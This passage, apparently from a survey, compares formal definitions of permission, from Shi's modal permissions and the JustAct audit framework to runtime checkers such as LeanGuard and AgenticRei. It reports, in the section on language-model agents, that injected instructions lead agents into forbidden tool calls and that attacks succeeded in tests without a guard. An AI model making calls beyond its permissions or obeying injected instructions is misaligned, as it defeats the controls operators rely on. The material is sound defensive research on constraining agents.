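In Shi's example, a city lets a factory dump any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. Another factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100. Dumping 20 grams ensures that the fish survive, while dumping 60 only admits it, meaning that they survive if the upstream factory dumps little enough. The regulation could therefore allow up to 40 grams if the factory must ensure survival, or up to 100 if it must only admit it.

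Shi combines this distinction with the difference between "some action" and "every action" to define four permissions for an agent a and an outcome φ:

| Permission | Formula | True in a state if |
|---|---|---|
| weak permission to admit | WAₐφ | at least one permitted action of a admits φ |
| weak permission to ensure | WEₐφ | at least one permitted action of a ensures φ |
| strong permission to ensure | SEₐφ | every action of a that ensures φ is permitted |
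| strong permission to admit | SAₐφ | every action of a that admits φ is permitted |

"Weak" and "strong" do not have von Wright's meanings here, since neither depends on whether an explicit norm exists.

To see the four come apart, suppose a1 can wait, download slowly or download at full speed. At the same moment, another user either stays idle or downloads at full speed. The server crashes only if both download at full speed. Waiting and downloading slowly therefore ensure that the server stays up, and downloading at full speed only admits it. The table shows which permissions a1 has under four policies, with φ as "the server stays up":

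| What a1 may do | WA | WE | SE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait, download slowly or download at full speed | true | true | true | true |
| wait or download slowly | true | true | true | false |
| download slowly | true | true | false | false |
| download at full speed | true | false | false | false |

If a2 forbids full speed, it forbids an action that admits φ, so SA becomes false. If a1 also has to fetch a backup every night and isn't allowed to wait, a2 forbids an action that ensures φ, so SE becomes false too. If the backup has to finish by morning and a1 is only allowed to download at full speed, a1 has no permitted action that ensures φ, so WE is false.

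The strong permission SE can be true even when no action ensures the outcome. Let φ now be "a1 has the whole file by midnight", and suppose this requires a1 to download at full speed while the second user is idle. No action of a1 ensures φ, so SE is true under every policy, even one that only lets a1 wait. A modeller who verifies SE should also check that some action ensures the outcome.

SE does not forbid anything either. It is true in the first row of the table, although a1 may download at full speed and the server may crash. Shi's commentary on the factory adds that it should not dump more than 40 grams, but this does not follow from the truth condition. To express the stricter reading, the modeller can combine two formulas:

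SEₐφ ∧ ¬WAₐ¬φ

The first part means that every action that ensures φ is permitted, and the second means that no permitted action can lead to the opposite of φ. Both are true exactly when the permitted actions are the ones that ensure φ. Of the four policies above, only "wait or download slowly" meets this condition when φ is "the server stays up".

### What a program can work out

A model checker is a program that finds the states in which a formula is true. For Shi's language, the time it needs grows in proportion to

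|φ| × (|S| + |M| + |Δ|)

where |φ| is the size of the formula, |S| the number of states, |M| the number of possible transitions and |Δ| the number of available actions. This is fast for a given transition system, but the system itself can be enormous, because |M| counts at least one transition for every combination of the agents' actions in every state.

Shi also proves that none of the four permissions can be defined in terms of the other three, so a checker needs all four. The proof requires either two agents or actions with uncertain results. If there is only one agent and each action has one definite result, ensuring and admitting are the same, and only the difference between weak and strong permission remains.

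The third result is a complete logic. Its nine axiom schemes and four inference rules can derive everything that follows from a set of permissions in all transition systems, so a program can reason about a policy without building the whole system. Some conclusions are true only because they concern actions that don't exist. For example, if a1 has a permitted action that ensures the server stays up, the logic implies that the other user is permitted every action that ensures a crash. The other user has no such action, because if both agents acted at once, the server would have to both stay up and crash.

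Shi's permissions cover one step at a time. If a1 may download only once a day, a download in the morning rules out another in the afternoon. Shi leaves such multi-step constraints for future work, although a modeller can handle simple cases by recording in the state whether a1 has already downloaded that day.

### Justifying an action with statements

A transition system is of little use for an audit if nobody knows all the rules. For instance, a hospital may want to keep its data policy private because the policy reveals who its patients are. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) therefore requires the acting agent to supply enough of the rules to prove that its action is permitted.

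Agents in their framework make *statements*, which are messages that contain rules or facts and identify their author. An *agreement* is a message that the agents currently accept as their common terms. Every action comes with a *payload*, the set of messages that justifies it, and names one agreement as its basis. The action is permitted if it passes three tests:

1. It is *valid*: the rules and facts in the payload are acceptable together. In the language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use, this means that they do not imply "error".
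2. It is *sourced*: somebody has really stated every message in the payload.
3. It is *based*: the agreement it names is in the payload and is currently in force.

In symbols,

permitted(c, a) = valid(a) ∧ sourced(c, a) ∧ based(c, a)

where a is the action and c is the configuration, which records the statements made, the actions taken and the agreements in force.

Suppose the community has agreed that a download from a2's server is an error unless a2 authorises it. The provider, a2, has stated that it authorises anyone who is a member according to a3, and a3 has stated that a1 is a member. To justify its download, a1 names the agreement and includes both statements in the payload. The table shows how this can go wrong:

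| a1's justification | Valid | Sourced | Based |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains the current agreement and both statements | yes | yes | yes |
| leaves out a3's statement | no | yes | yes |
| contains a statement by a3 that a1 made up | yes | no | yes |
| relies on last year's agreement, which the community has replaced | yes | yes | no |

A provider's outdated membership list no longer causes a mistake about permission, because the tests don't use it. But a2 can still lock a1 out despite the proof.

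### Permissions that last and permissions that do not

Agents in such a system never have complete information, so Esterhuyse and colleagues ask whether something an agent learns later can overturn a permission. They call a change of configuration *growing* if it keeps all earlier statements and actions, though agreements may change freely. They prove that an action permitted in one configuration is also permitted in any later, grown configuration where the agreement it names is still in force.

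The proof takes each test in turn. Validity depends only on the action's own payload, so it cannot change. A statement cannot be unmade, so the action stays sourced. The theorem assumes that the agreement is still in force, and Esterhuyse and colleagues show separately that this assumption can fail. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that new agreements cannot refute a decision that an action is permitted. This is right if the decision is about whether the action was permitted when it was taken. A download that complied with last week's agreement remains compliant, but a1 may not be permitted to repeat it today.

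The theorem helps auditors whose records are incomplete. If nobody has stated one of the messages in a1's payload by now, nobody had stated it when a1 acted, so the action was prohibited. If every message has been stated by now, the definitions alone don't show that the action was permitted, since a3 might have confirmed a1's membership only after the download. The prototype rules this out by accepting an action only when its statements already exist.

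Lasting permissions are less convenient for an authority that changes its mind. If a2 later states that it no longer authorises members, a1 can leave the new statement out of its payload and rely on the earlier one. To stop a1, the agents have to change the agreement.

### A test with medical data

Esterhuyse and colleagues tested the framework by rebuilding BRANE, a system for processing medical data across organisations. Their scenarios feature two Dutch organisations, the hospital St. Antonius and the research institute SURF, but the events and individual users are fictitious.

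In the first scenario, an analyst called Amy wants to know how many patients the hospital has. Under the agreement, nobody may read the hospital's patient data, or anything derived from it, without the hospital's authorisation. The hospital counts the patients itself, so Amy only has to read the result. She could read it immediately, but every observer would find that prohibited, so she waits until the hospital authorises her. Meanwhile, a user called Dan states that he controls the patient data. His statement has no effect, because nobody has a reason to include it in a justification.

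A later scenario shows how hard it is to withdraw a permission. SURF regrets having provided some data unconditionally, and regains control only when the agents replace the agreement. In the same scenario, an administrator suspects a leak and removes all agreements. Every new action then fails the third test, so no agent can act with permission until the administrator restores an agreement.

The prototype logs violations but does not prevent or punish them. Esterhuyse and colleagues wrote it in the programming language Rust and checked their theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies proofs. The proofs do not cover the whole prototype, because the Rocq version does not define the function that works out what a policy implies.

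The framework has other limits. An agent may have to search through many combinations of statements to find a justification, and Esterhuyse and colleagues did not measure how long this takes. The agent and its auditors also have to see the statements, so in one scenario SURF learns the names of the hospital's patients. The framework does not include obligations to act by a deadline, such as an obligation for a2 to send the file by a certain time.

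### Checking a language-model agent before it acts

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that send a message or change an order. An instruction hidden in a document can lead an agent to call the wrong tool. Several definitions published in 2026 therefore treat permission as the result of a check placed between the model and its tools.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use three kinds of rules: permits, requirements and forbids. Their system, LeanGuard, allows a call if and only if

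(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

counting only the rules that apply to the call. Suppose a1 is a language-model agent that calls a download tool. The provider could write a permit for members, a requirement that a1's user has confirmed the download, and a forbid for times when the server is overloaded. If a1's membership record is missing, the check fails with an error and LeanGuard denies the call. Rules can also refer to the past, for example to whether the user confirmed this download earlier.

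A forbid always overrides a permit, so if a2 wrote its policy as a general ban with an exception for members, members would still be banned. Instead, a2 has to leave out the ban and rely on the default, which denies every call without a permit.

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate definition of the policy in temporal logic, which describes what is true at different times. This protects a2's server only if LeanGuard receives accurate facts and every call that matters. The proof does not show that a2 wrote the right policy.

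They tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without it, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, and with it they made none. But the formal rules covered only part of the written policies. A language model acting as judge found breaches in 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and in 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its denials. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%.

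In a second test, attackers gave the agents malicious instructions directly. LeanGuard reduced the attackers' success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test policy did not let them change anything.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AgenticRei, in which a permission can override a prohibition. A permission specifies an actor, an action and the constraints under which it applies. The system permits an action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule permits it. The policy's author can state which of two named rules has priority. In one example, an organisation forbids all agents to export regulated data but permits those with a credential from its compliance authority to do so, and gives the permission priority. A provider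 could use the same method to write its ban and its exception for members that a3 has authorised.

A permission in AgenticRei can also create a duty, such as telling the security officer about newly installed software. The system can block a forbidden action, but it can only track whether the agent later fulfils a duty. Its log records the policy version used for each decision, so an auditor can find out which rules applied. The prototype took less than ten milliseconds per decision in preliminary tests, though it only simulates the cryptographic check of credentials.

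Language-model agents often hand tasks to other agents, so other definitions from 2026 specify what authority they can pass on. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent is authorised only if a human has the permission, a valid chain of delegation connects that human to the agent, and a valid chain of scopes and sessions covers the access. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds that a grant cannot be broader than the one it comes from in purpose, data types, operations or destinations, and must allow fewer further delegations. If a1 is not allowed to send the file to an outside address, it cannot let a helper do so.

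The definition in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires all of an action's effects to fall under a single current grant, so an agent cannot combine a grant to read private files with another to send messages. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes permission depend on six conditions. One is that the system can record the action, so the agent may not act if the log is unavailable.

### Choosing a definition

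The table compares the main definitions. For LeanGuard and AgenticRei, "violation" means carrying out an action that the policy does not allow.

| Definition | What must be known | Is violation possible? | Is enforcement represented? | What can a program check? | How are conflicts settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs, goals and violations (Boella and van der Torre) | what the authority believes, observes and wants, and how it ranks its goals | yes | yes, as the authority's choice | each agent's best decision, if the model is small | by the authority's ranking of its goals |
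| ranked input/output logic (Boella and van der Torre) | the norms, their ranking and the facts | yes | no | what the norms permit in a situation | by the ranking of the norms |
| defeasible logic (Governatori and colleagues) | the rules, their priorities and the facts | yes | only as penalties written into the rules | what the rules permit, even for large sets of rules | by priorities; unranked rules can block each other |
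| permitted actions and outcomes (Shi) | every agent's options and their possible results | yes | no | which of the four permissions hold in each state | by the modeller, before labelling the actions |
| justified actions (Esterhuyse and colleagues) | the action's payload, whether its statements were made and the current agreements | yes | no, but the prototype keeps a log for auditors | whether an action was permitted | by the agreement and the test for validity |
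| LeanGuard (Sankar and colleagues) | trusted facts about the system and its history | not for calls that LeanGuard checks | yes, as prevention | each call before it takes effect | forbids and unmet requirements override permits |
| AgenticRei (Joshi and colleagues) | the agent, action, resource and credentials | not for actions it intercepts, but agents can neglect duties | yes, as prevention and by tracking duties | each action before it takes effect | by priorities between named rules |

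The definition by beliefs, goals and violations is better for a user deciding whether to rely on a permission, because it can predict when a provider that is mistaken or ignores its own rules will lock the user out. For someone drafting or interpreting a code, ranked input/output logic shows whether an explicit permission would still hold after a later ban, and defeasible logic is more practical if the code is long.

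A designer can use Shi's permissions to check whether agents can follow the rules and still avoid a bad outcome, whatever others do. Organisations that share data but want to keep parts of their policies private can use JustAct to audit one another.

LeanGuard is the better choice for a single operator who can route every tool call through one checker and wants prohibitions without exceptions. AgenticRei is better if several authorities issue conflicting rules or if permissions come with duties.
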